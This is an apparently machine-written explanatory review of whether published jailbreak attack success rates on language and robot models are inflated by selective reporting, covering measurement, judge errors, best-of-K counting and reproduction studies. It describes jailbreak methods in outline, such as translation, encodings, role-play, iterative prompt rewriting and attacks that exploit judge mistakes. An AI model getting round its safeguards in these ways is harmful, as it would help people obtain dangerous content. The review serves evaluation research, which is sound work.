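# Are published attack success rates on language and robot models inflated by selective reporting?

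## What a reported attack success rate is, and how selection could distort it

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers use it to measure how well artificial intelligence systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, resist misuse. Papers that introduce a new attack often report rates between 80 and 100 percent. Critics suspect that researchers publish the attacks, prompts and settings that worked and leave out the rest. Others think the published rates are accurate, or that they understate the danger.

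### From a request to a percentage

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as one for help building a phishing website. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and describes their aim as misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on what a system may output. Jailbreaks are a type of adversarial attack, an input designed to make a machine-learning system go wrong. Researchers first spent years altering pictures so that image-recognition programs mislabeled them, a problem that *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) calls largely unsolved after a decade of work. More recent targets include robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction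 into movements.

Suppose a team has a new jailbreak and wants a figure for it. The team collects 50 base requests, each of them harmful as it stands. The attack then transforms every base request into a new prompt, for instance by adding a string of characters at the end or by recoding the text so that it no longer looks like English. The team sends each new prompt to the target model, which is simply the model under attack, and collects the response. (If the team built the attack on one model and it also works on another, researchers speak of transfer.)

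Next comes the judge. This can be a person, a list of words to search for, a classifier trained for the job, or a second language model with grading instructions. The judge compares the response with the original base request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If it returns 1 for 40 of the 50 requests, the ASR is 40/50, or 80 percent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the procedure out in symbols, and for the simplest case, with one response to each request, it comes to:

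ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is one of the n base requests, τ is the attack's transformation, L is the target model and J is the judge. The team chose all of these.

The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate counts the attacker's goals (the base requests) rather than individual attacks. A team may send thousands of prompts for 50 goals and count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. The judge's verdict is also an imperfect measure of whether the model really did the harmful thing.

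Policymakers also read these numbers. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for governments, cited falling success rates as a sign that training methods had improved that year. Those rates were for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read.

Strictly, "80 percent" describes only what happened to 50 requests on one model under one judge, and it can be true of those requests. Readers usually also want to know how often the attack would work on other requests of the same kind, or whether it beats an older attack. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival of the patients in the study is a fact and the superiority of the treatment is an inference from it. That inference requires patients who resemble the people doctors will later treat. Selection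 leaves the figure true of the 50 requests but makes inferences like these unreliable.

Selective reporting differs from statistical noise, but it can turn noise into bias. Test sets in this field are small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that with 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 42 to 58 percent. The same method gives roughly 66 to 90 percent for 40 successes in 50. This noise can lower a measured rate as easily as raise it, but if researchers publish only the runs that came out high, the errors no longer cancel.

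### The file drawer

The worry about missing failures comes from the behavioral sciences. Researchers there commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Where no effect exists, about one study in 20 will still pass this test. If journals print only the studies that pass, readers will see only positive findings, even for effects that don't exist.

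The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979) described the extreme case, in which journals publish the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by mistake while the other 95 percent sit in file drawers. Rosenthal listed several writers who had already suspected the problem, the earliest of them Theodore Sterling in 1959. Because nobody knew how many studies went unpublished, Rosenthal offered a way to calculate how many hidden null results (studies that found no effect) a given conclusion could tolerate.

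*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished was rational when looking up someone else's failure took more effort than repeating the experiment.

Failures can also go unreported within a published study. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) distinguish the file-drawer effect, where whole studies go unpublished, from selective reporting, where researchers try several analyses or ways of choosing the data and report those that gave a significant result. For example, researchers might check the data halfway through and then decide whether to collect more, record many outcomes and choose among them afterward, or decide how to treat outliers after seeing the results. Head and colleagues found signs of selective reporting across the sciences in the pattern of published p-values, the numbers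 that significance tests produce, but the distortion was probably small compared with the real effects researchers were measuring. So selective reporting can be common in a field without overturning its main conclusions.

Researchers disagree about whether hiding whole studies does more damage than selective reporting within a study. Simonsohn (2016), in *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that’s OK*, argues that unpublished studies hardly matter. To fill one paper with four successful studies of an effect that does not exist, a researcher would need to hide 76 failed ones, and few people could keep that up or go on believing in the effect while they did. It is much easier to p-hack a single study, which means adjusting it until the result is significant. Simonsohn says a little p-hacking gives a better than 60 percent chance of a significant result when no effect exists.

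That argument depends on failed studies taking a lot of effort, and in attack research the effort varies enormously. Trying another wording may take minutes, while an attack that searches for its wording by computation can take 256,000 passes through the model for a single request, by Beyer and colleagues' count. When attempts are quick, a researcher can produce 76 failures in an afternoon, and it becomes hard to say whether they were 76 unpublished studies or 76 unreported settings of one study.

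Another difference from psychology papers is that attack papers rarely depend on a significance test, so their results don't have to cross a 5 percent threshold. Head and colleagues note, however, that publication bias comes from the rewards for reporting strong results, not from p-values themselves. An ASR of 95 percent is a stronger result than one of 35 percent. Machine learning researchers had a similar concern before chatbots. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a researcher who wants to promote a new algorithm and chooses which datasets to report. It warns that the fewer datasets the researcher reports, the more the report may favor the best results. It also cites a case in which an apparent advance in language modeling was due to the choice of random starting values.

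### Five places where selection can enter

Beyer and colleagues divide a safety test into three stages: the dataset, the attack algorithm and the evaluation of the responses. A researcher can select at each stage, and can also choose which target models to report and whether to publish. The figures below are invented and continue the example of the 50 requests.

1. Whole studies. A team tries an idea, reaches 10 percent and drops it without writing anything up. The average ASR in print then sits above the average for all the ideas that people tried.
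2. Configurations. A configuration is one setting of an attack's adjustable parts, such as its template, its encoding or its number of rounds. Reporting only the best one pushes the number up, even if the configurations do not really differ. Say a team tests ten of them, and each has a true success rate of 70 percent. If each request is an independent draw, the luckiest of the ten will score about 40 out of 50 on average, and the team can report 80 percent.
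3. Prompts. If the team removes the ten requests that the model refused, 40 out of 50 becomes 40 out of 40. Adding mild requests that the model would have answered anyway also raises the rate.
4. Target models. A team that attacks six models and reports the three that gave way will show a higher rate than the six together would.
5. The judge. One judge may pass 40 of the 50 responses and a stricter one only 25. Reporting the lenient verdict raises the ASR from 50 to 80 percent without changing a word of what the model wrote.

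Leaving out whole studies is the file-drawer effect. The other four are forms of selective reporting, and a single paper can combine them. Researchers can do all this without intending to deceive. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, describe the massaging of data and tests as active but not necessarily conscious. A team that adjusts its attack until it works may see this as ordinary engineering.

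Chuard and colleagues' main finding concerns selection in the opposite direction, against significant results. They looked at behavioral ecology experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned animals to groups and then checked, hoping to find no difference, whether the groups differed in some way that could confuse the result, such as body size. Chance alone should produce a significant difference in about 5 percent of papers, or 12 or 13 of the 250 they examined, but they found four. They think the most likely explanation is that researchers left out tests that showed a significant difference.

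Defenders of AI models also have a reason to be selective, since a company announcing a new model or a researcher proposing a new safeguard would like the ASR to be low. Either could lower it by testing against old attacks, allowing one attempt per request, favoring requests that the model refuses reliably, picking a strict judge, or leaving out a test in which the attack succeeded. A literature with both attack papers and defense papers could therefore contain some ASRs that are too high and others that are too low.

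### Running an attack again

Other researchers can check a published rate by trying the attack themselves. Reproduction means running it under the paper's own settings, with the same requests, target, configuration and judge. Replication means testing the paper's claim under new settings, for example on other models or with other prompts. Scientists do not use the two words consistently. In *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking*, a result counts as reproducible if it turns up again in a new dataset, which is replication under the definitions above.

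A reproduction can fail because the original paper left out a necessary detail, because the company behind the model has since changed it, or because the first figure was high by chance. A failed replication may mean only that the original claim was narrower than it sounded.

The two checks also catch different kinds of selection. If random variation in the model's responses produced the high rate of the team that picked the luckiest of ten equal configurations, rerunning that configuration with fresh responses should bring the rate back toward 70 percent. If the team had instead removed the requests that the model refused, a reproduction would use the same shortened list and could return the same high rate every time, so only a test on other requests would expose the inflation.

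## Three positions on the published record

Researchers who have examined published attack success rates disagree about how they mislead. Some think the rates are too high. Others accept most of them as descriptions of particular tests but object to how people compare them. Still others think the rates make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker gets more chances than a test allows. These researchers were mostly not asking about unpublished failures, so using any of the three views to answer that question goes somewhat beyond their papers.

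### The record overstates attacks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) say in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that it is perhaps "more common than not" for jailbreak developers to exaggerate substantially how well their jailbreaks work. One of their examples is a jailbreak that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers had published the start of an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to be explaining how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack and read the full answers, they found nothing a bomb-maker could use.

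Souly and colleagues argue that the field lacked a good standard test, so each team put together its own requests and judge, and the usual choices pushed the success rate up. Some request lists included questions that models answer without any attack. Many judges counted any response other than a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues also argue that the jailbreaks best at getting past a model's safety training tend to make the model less competent, so the answers they obtain are often poor, which a judge that checks only for refusals will not detect.

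Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *GuidedBench* after reviewing the jailbreak literature. For each request, they listed the things and steps an attacker would need to know. The best attack they tested supplied about 30 percent of the list on average, although the developers of some jailbreaks had reported near-perfect success rates.

A more recent paper, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), describes a mechanism that closely resembles selective reporting, except that the attack does the selecting. Some attacks generate many responses and keep the one that a judge scores highest. Others use the judge's score to guide the search for a better prompt. Both methods tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's weaknesses. According to the paper, many attacks owe part of their success rate to the judge's mistakes, although nobody designed them to exploit those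 mistakes.

None of these papers accuses anyone of hiding failed attacks. Souly and colleagues blame the lack of a standard, and Huang and colleagues blame judges that lack criteria for each request. Attributing the exaggeration to selective reporting requires a further assumption, that teams free to choose their requests, judge and settings usually end up with choices that make their attack look stronger. That is plausible, but these papers measure how large the exaggeration is, not how it arose. Huang and colleagues also found errors that made some attacks look weaker than they were, because some judges missed harmful answers that the model had wrapped in safety warnings or presented as educational.

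### The numbers measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues think the main fault lies in the comparisons people draw. Extending their analogy with clinical trials, they note that no one would accept two-year survival under a new treatment and three-year survival under the old one as evidence that the new treatment is better. They found similar comparisons in well-known attack papers. One team concluded that its own method was more effective than a rival method. Both reported success rates may have been correct, but the team counted its own method as successful if the best of 392 responses to a request succeeded, and allowed the rival only one response.

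An estimand is the quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. To define one for a jailbreak, a team must specify what counts as success, what population of requests the test set represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many teams skip this step and go straight from a vague idea such as "safety" to a list of prompts and a judge. They argue that rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare their estimands and each rate validly measures its own estimand.

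Using the same test for everyone does not guarantee the second condition, because a judge can make more mistakes with one model's responses than with another's. Beyer and colleagues found biases of this kind across both attacks and models. Judges also apply different definitions of success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out, so an attack can look strong or weak depending on which judge a team picked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) switched judges, and an attack based on translation fell from the top of their ranking to the bottom. The checklist score in *GuidedBench* gives partial credit, while the rates it seems to correct count each request as either broken or not, so the two measure different quantities.

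Chouldechova and colleagues do not claim that the published numbers are accurate, however, and they do not discuss unpublished studies. Much of their paper covers test sets with "harmful" requests that are not harmful and judges that make mistakes, which are reasons to think some rates are wrong even without comparison to other rates. The case of the 392 responses best supports the milder reading, that the fault is comparison and not concealment, because the mismatch was visible in the team's own description of its experiment. Other papers are less open. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the definition of the success rate ambiguous and the code that computed it missing.

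The direction of the mismatches also matters, because accidental ones would favor the older method about as often as the new one. In this case, the mismatch favored the team's own new method. If most mismatches did the same, the comparison problem would be a form of overstatement after all.

### The record understates the danger

An attacker may need only one attempt to work. Someone who wants a phishing website loses little if nine prompts fail and a tenth produces a usable answer. On this view, the highest attack success rate is the relevant one, and the highest published rate is too low because nobody has tested every attack.

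*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument. An attack usually has many possible configurations, and different configurations break different requests. Union coverage, the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks, is therefore at least as high as the best single configuration's success rate, and testing another configuration can raise it but never lower it. For one attack on a small open model, the best configuration broke 81 percent of the requests, while the configurations together broke all of them.

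They take seriously the objection that a best-case rate already shows what an attacker can do, but they reply that this rate covers only one configuration and attackers can switch between configurations. A table with a separate rate for each configuration doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't show whether the configurations broke the same requests.

Other work points the same way:

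- Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking and defending language models, distinguish average-case from worst-case security. Newer models may well resist the average attack better, they say, but worst-case security has barely improved, and a rare success does more damage as models become more capable. They also say that human experts find worse failures than automated attacks do, which would make the rates from automated attacks a lower bound.
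- Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a change in the style of a response can make some judges miss harmful content, so a low success rate may give false comfort.
- Souly and colleagues calculated that an attacker who tried all their jailbreaks and kept the best result for each request would almost always get a full score. They regard most individual jailbreaks as overrated and the models as highly vulnerable, and there is no contradiction in that.

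Maple and colleagues similarly think a headline rate understates how many requests an attacker can succeed with and overstates how well the attack typically performs, since the best configuration can do far better than the average one. They don't discuss whether weaker results go unpublished.

The argument has two weak points. Each added configuration gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, so measured union coverage can rise through errors alone. Attempts can also have consequences for the person making them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often led to suspended accounts.

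### Existence proofs and measurements

Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of attack papers. Much of this research is red teaming, in which evaluators search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, showing that a model can do something it should not without claiming how often it does. Their criticism applies only when people turn the results into rates and compare them. Rando and colleagues think it is worth showing that someone can manipulate a model into producing harmful content even if no one can quantify the harm, but that work meant to advance scientific understanding needs a precisely defined problem. They want researchers to state in each paper which of the two they are doing.

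Suppose a team breaks a model once and discards 200 failed attempts. The success is still an existence proof, because the model did produce the harmful answer, but a report that omits the failures is worthless as a measurement of how often the attack works.

Unless someone reads the winning response carefully, the number of discarded attempts matters even to an existence proof, because the success might not be real. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, then 100 harmless responses have about a 63 percent chance of yielding at least one false success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking from many responses amplifies false positives in this way.

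Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs each kind of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model were risky divided by its probability if the model were acceptable. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

The first question is whether a model can produce a given output at all. If the procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5 percent. For rare behaviors, a test with no successes has a ratio close to 1, however large the test is.

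The answer changes when the question is how often the model misbehaves. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which a share p of prompts draws a harmful response and one in which the share is half that. If n roughly independent prompts produce no harmful response, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts, this comes to 0.77 when p is 1 in 1,000, which is very weak evidence of safety, and about 0.07 when p is 1 in 100, which is strong evidence. In the second case, even a test with one harmful response favors the safer hypothesis, because the tester would expect about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one. So a single harmful response can prove that a model is capable of producing it and also suggest that the model rarely does.

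Kaur also argues that tests should not be chosen by success rate. An attack that works 90 percent of the time on both risky and acceptable models does not help distinguish them, while one that works 90 percent of the time on risky models and 10 percent of the time on acceptable ones is very informative. A success rate on a single target does not show which kind of attack it is.

Government-backed assessments now carry similar warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team that finds no problem has not shown that the risk is low, and that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they run. It also notes that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results.

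### Common ground and open questions

All three views can be right about the same data, as in the invented example of the 50 requests. The team's 80 percent success rate fell to 50 percent under a stricter judge. But if the team also tried other configurations, and 48 of the requests were each broken by at least one configuration, including the original, union coverage was 96 percent. None of these figures can be fairly compared with those of an earlier paper that allowed one response per request, because this team allowed ten.

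The critics all think that a bare percentage means little until readers know how the team arrived at it, and that judges make mistakes that matter. They also agree that jailbreaks can work, and even Souly and colleagues, who complain about exaggeration, name two that they consider effective. The remaining dispute is over five questions on which the critics differ or lack evidence.

1. Which quantity should the number estimate? It could be the success of a typical configuration, of the best one, or of all of them together, and it could allow one response or many. Experiments can't settle this alone, because the answer depends on the use. A researcher comparing two attacks needs equal conditions, while a company worried about one catastrophic answer needs something close to the worst case.
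2. Do the numbers come back when others run the attack? Projects such as *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attacks into runnable code, make this easier to check. With commercial models a lower rate is hard to interpret, since, as Rando and colleagues point out, companies update them without notice.
3. Is a judged success a real one? People who check by hand do not all use the same standard. Souly and colleagues want an answer that would help the attacker. The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice.
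4. Does the rate hold on fresh requests, on current models and on robots? A rate can be entirely accurate for an old model and an easy list of requests and still say little about the systems people use today. With a robot, there is the further question of what the machine physically does.
5. How many failures are missing? The critics worked from published attacks, and no amount of retesting those will reveal how many ideas never reached a paper. The missing failures would matter to a researcher judging whether a new idea is likely to work, but hardly at all to an attacker, who can simply use the attacks in print.

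## Do reported success rates come back when others run the attack?

Mostly they do, if the second team copies the first team's settings closely. The main evidence is *Jailbreak Foundry*, a project in which AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and ran each one under its own paper's conditions. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported. But Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published rates. On the eight models they tested, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by less than eight percentage points.

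### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

Three AI agents turned each paper into a working program. A planner read the paper and wrote a specification of the attack's steps, prompts and default settings. A coder wrote the program. An auditor then compared the program with the specification line by line and returned it for correction until the auditor found no faults or reached a limit on the number of rounds. For 22 of the attacks, the original researchers had released usable code, which the agents consulted where the paper was vague. For the other eight, the agents had only the paper.

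The auditor read the code without running it, so it could not favor versions that scored well. The number of audit rounds an attack went through also correlated only weakly (0.19) with its later success rate.

The project's team then ran each attack on the paper's own request list and target model. They kept the paper's judge where feasible and otherwise used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a paper reported several results, they took the one in its main table for the most recent GPT model.

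The published rates average 84.0 percent and the rebuilt ones 84.3 percent. Fourteen attacks did better than their papers reported, fourteen did worse and two matched exactly. The largest fall was 16 points and the largest rise 20, but 24 of the 30 landed within ten points of the published figure. The mean gap regardless of direction was 5.7 points according to the paper. (It comes to 5.9 from the listed success rates, because three of the printed differences do not match the rates beside them.)

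### What a match rules out

If researchers had invented their numbers, we would not expect other people's programs to reproduce them, especially not the eight that the agents built from text alone.

Rates inflated by luck should also have fallen when the attacks were rebuilt. If most of these papers had published the luckiest of ten equal configurations on 50 requests, as in the earlier example, the rebuilt rates should have been roughly ten points lower. Treating the 30 attacks as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −3 to +3 points, so luck on that scale cannot have been the norm in these papers. A smaller amount could have gone unnoticed, because choosing the luckiest of ten equal configurations on a list of 500 requests adds less than three points.

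This test would miss most other kinds of selection, as it missed the shortened request list in that example. If the original researchers had tried 40 templates and published the one that really was the best, the rebuilt attack would use that template too and score just as well. *Jailbreak Foundry* is strong evidence that the published experiments happened roughly as described, but it can't show how many other experiments the researchers left out.

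### How the reproduction could favor the papers

Some of the project's choices made agreement more likely. The most important was a repair step for rebuilt attacks whose success rates were more than ten points below the published ones. The team gave each of these attacks to another agent, which looked for reasons the rate might be too low and patched the program. The team kept the patch if the new rate was at least as high as the old one. Six attacks went through this step. Four others ended up more than ten points above the published rates, and the procedure had no equivalent step for them.

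Treating the two directions differently is defensible, since a bug in an attack will usually weaken it, but it still pushes the average up. According to the paper, the repairs cut the mean shortfall of the six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without that improvement, the mean difference for all 30 would be about −1.5 points. The final rates listed for the six attacks imply a slightly larger improvement, which would put the mean without repairs at about −1.8.

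The biggest overshoot came from a rebuilt attack that hides key words and has the model fill them in, which scored 88 percent against a published 68. The paper attributes this partly to stronger retries in the rebuilt version, so here too the agents had improved the attack as well as copied it. Those extra 20 points should not offset an exaggerated rate in another paper. Leaving out both variants of this attack lowers the mean difference to −1.0, and undoing the repairs as well lowers it to about −3. This last figure is harsh on the papers because it corrects only the errors that favor them, but even then the published rates are only a few points too high on average.

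The team considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two widely used lists of harmful requests. This rule excluded papers that used only their own requests, where authors had the most freedom to choose convenient ones. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, while more than 200 attacks have been cataloged, according to the conference slides for *Jailbreak Foundry*. The good agreement in this group may not extend to the rest.

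The listed rates also show a pattern that the overall average hides:

| Group of attacks | Number | Mean published rate (%) | Mean rebuilt rate (%) | Mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 84.0 | 84.3 | +0.3 |
| Published rate of 90 percent or more | 15 | 95.3 | 92.0 | −3.2 |
| Published rate below 90 percent | 15 | 72.8 | 76.5 | +3.7 |
| Original code available | 22 | 81.8 | 83.8 | +2.0 |
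| No original code | 8 | 90.0 | 85.6 | −4.5 |

*Differences come from the unrounded means.*

When others reran the attacks, the highest published rates fell a little and the lower ones rose. Some of this is unavoidable, since a rate of 100 percent can't rise, and any group chosen for its high scores will include some that were high by luck. Still, people tend to cite the attacks with the highest rates, and subtracting about three percentage points from those rates seems fair.

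### When the code is missing

For the eight attacks without original code, the reproduced success rates averaged 4.5 points below the reported ones, while for the 22 with code they averaged 2.0 points above. Researchers who don't release code may publish less reliable numbers, or the agents may have reproduced the attacks less accurately when they had no code to work from.

The attacks without code also started from higher published rates than those with code, so they had less room to rise. They include all three attacks whose judges changed from people in the original study to GPT-4o in the rerun.

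*Jailbreak Foundry* had agents rebuild five attacks twice, once with the original code and once from the paper alone. The mean success rate was 86.3 percent with the code and 66.5 percent without it, compared with 77.0 percent in the original papers. Losing the code lowered the rate by about five points for two of the attacks, but by 48.6 points for one that places the model in game-theory scenarios over several turns. The five attacks are not a typical sample, because the team chose some of them for their unusually large gains over the published rates. Even so, the drop without the code supports the second explanation.

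The code included mundane details that papers often leave out, such as default values, the exact formatting of prompts and the rules for retrying after a failure. Together, these details can change the success rate by more than the difference between a mediocre attack and an impressive one.

Anyone who rebuilt the game-theory attack from the paper's text alone would have seen a success rate of about half the published 100 percent, and might well have accused its developers of exaggerating. The result also depends on the skill of whoever rebuilds the attack. When the team replaced the planner with a different AI model, the same attack's success rate fell from 100 to 46 percent, even with the original code available. With no planner it reached 94 percent, so the replacement's bad plan lowered the success rate.

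Released code can have faults. In *AdversariaLLM*, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) call the field's programs, datasets and evaluation methods fragmented and "oftentimes buggy", and say this makes studies hard to reproduce and compare. To address this, they built a shared toolbox with twelve attacks.

A low rate in a rerun is therefore weak evidence against a paper unless someone has checked that the reimplementation is faithful. *Jailbreak Foundry* checked four attacks by hand against eight criteria, such as control flow and prompts, and all four passed. Even so, one of them had a success rate 13.5 points above its published rate. The attack with the largest shortfall, 16 points, also appeared to follow the original logic, and the repair step could not improve it. The team suspects that details such as message formatting and limits on response length caused the shortfall, but a published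 rate that was too high would produce the same result.

### Differences between honest runs

Two teams can also get different rates by chance. If an attack has a true success rate of 80 percent and each request is an independent draw, two runs on a list of 50 requests can differ by as much as 16 points.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) repeated four attacks on five open models with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Most success rates varied by no more than 20 percentage points across seeds, but one varied by 50. The test set had only ten prompts, so changing the verdict on one prompt moved the rate by ten points.

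They go further and argue that published rates are "systematically inflated". Their main evidence comes from a stricter count, in which a jailbreak succeeds only if the judge returns a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. This lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the prompt for another, the rate fell from 96 to 80 percent.

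A drop of this kind does not show that the original rate was too high, except for the attacks described earlier that keep searching until the judge counts a success. If a judge counts a borderline response as a success 90 percent of the time, the response has only a 35 percent chance of being counted ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰), so the stricter rule will lower the rate whenever the judge's verdicts vary. A single verdict from such a judge can also miss a real success. The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues turned off the judge's randomness.

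Results from others who ran the attacks show that some published jailbreaks are less reliable than they look. These jailbreaks are more likely to fall short for someone who needs a prompt to work every time than for someone who needs it to work once.

### Published rates that did not come back

Few other teams have published reruns under an attack's original settings. The clearest null result is still Souly and colleagues' test of the Scots Gaelic jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt eight attacks to fit the models and computers they had, and say their scores are not meant to reproduce the original ones. Sheng, Sun and colleagues built PixJail, which also uses AI agents to turn papers into working attacks, in this case jailbreaks of image generators. They say results in that area are difficult to reproduce because they depend on several stages, including the rewriting of the prompt, the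 safety filter and the judging of the image.

The MLCommons benchmark is the most substantial source of failures. (Carsten Maple also led the study of single configurations discussed earlier, but this is a separate project with a much larger team.) It uses 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. The team sent every request to a model in plain form and again after a jailbreak had transformed it, and the same automated judge assessed both responses. The difference between the two rates of safe responses is what they call the resilience gap:

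Resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The team implemented twelve but dropped one from the analysis because of a limitation in the judge.

They did not handicap the attacks by picking weak settings. For each one, they tried a range of documented configurations on about 15 separate requests and three models, then kept those with the highest success rates. Because these requests were not part of the final test, a configuration that had merely been lucky gained no advantage from it. (One of the three models did end up in the final test, and the team warns that its gap may be too high as a result.)

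Maple and colleagues write that "in some cases" they could not reproduce the published success rates, but they don't name the attacks or say how many there were. They keep the attack set secret so that developers cannot train models to pass the test and attackers cannot copy the methods. MLCommons shows authorized reviewers its records of how it validated each attack, but the details of these failures are unpublished.

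The team offers several explanations:

- Papers define success differently, and even those with similar definitions may judge responses by different methods.
- Some of the attacks are several years old, and the models in the original papers may have been easier to break.
- An attack tuned to one model or family of models may not transfer to others.

These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately, so it is not clear which one accounts for which failure. Any of them could be true whether or not the original paper reported a false number.

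### Small and negative gaps

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose 7.57 points, from 11.08 percent on plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. The rise was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller rise does not show that models have become safer.

The average combines very different results. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 percent for encodings, small alterations to the text and direct commands to ignore the rules.

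The attacks increased unsafe responses most where models had been safest. For requests about violent crime, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent. For sexual content, where models often gave unsafe responses to the plain request, the share fell from 20.31 to 17.67 percent. An attack can add little when a model already answers the plain request, and disguising the request may only confuse the model.

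Maple and colleagues suggest three reasons for the negative gaps. The model may have failed to understand the disguised request, the judge may have failed to understand the disguised answer, or the model may have recognized the jailbreak and refused because of it. Only the last would count as resistance, and the data do not distinguish between the three. If the judge is at fault, some of the attacks worked better than their benchmark scores suggest.

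The judge's errors also make the absolute rates hard to trust. On a human-labeled sample, it marked 16.4 percent of harmful responses as safe and 37.9 percent of safe responses as harmful. At those error rates, it would mark at least 37.9 percent of any set as harmful, even if every response were safe. The benchmark's reported rates are far lower, so the judge's error rates must have been different there, by an unknown amount.

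### Why the two projects disagree

*Jailbreak Foundry* carried out reproductions, while MLCommons carried out replications, with other models, other requests and another judge. Both results can therefore be right.

Differences in the settings mostly favored *Jailbreak Foundry*'s attacks. Of its 30 reruns, 28 targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. MLCommons tested popular open models available in 2026, using requests chosen partly because most models handled them safely without an attack. MLCommons also counted an attack as successful only if the response endorsed the harmful behavior or gave practical help with it.

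MLCommons also did not let PAIR and similar attacks adapt to the target during the test. These attacks depend on querying the target repeatedly and adjusting the prompt according to its replies, but MLCommons prepared its prompts in advance and, apart from one overlap it found afterward, did not test them on any model that had helped create them. For these attacks, the benchmark therefore measured transfer to other models, which is usually harder than breaking the model the attack was built on.

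Maple and colleagues' paper on single configurations cites an earlier study, *Bag of Tricks* (2024), in which the target model's size, its standing instructions, the conversation format and the number of attempts all materially affected success rates.

One model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, appears in both projects. MLCommons measured a gap of only 3.3 points for it. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran its 30 rebuilt attacks with a single request list and judge, and their mean success rate was 74.5 percent on GPT-4o and 9.13 percent on GPT-OSS 120B. The rebuilt attacks had closely matched the success rates in their original papers but mostly failed on GPT-OSS 120B, so changing the target model can be enough to make a reproducible success rate seem irreproducible.

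## How attempts and settings are counted

A reproducible success rate may still depend more on how many tries the attack got than on how good the attack is. Researchers choose how many responses to draw for each request, and often how many settings to try before they report one. These choices can raise a success rate from 30 to 80 percent. On some older models, resending the original request works nearly as well as the best jailbreaks.

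### From one response to many

In a one-shot test, the researchers draw a single response to each request. In a best-of-K test, they draw up to K responses and count the request as broken if any of them passes the judge. Suppose each response to a request has the same probability p of passing, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p and all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

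P(at least one success in K responses) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each response to a request, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent over ten responses and 98 percent over 392, even though the attack and the model are the same.

Attempts are not independent when an attack such as PAIR uses each reply to write the next prompt. Repeating a prompt may also add nothing if the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, is set to 0. The model then gives nearly the same response every time.

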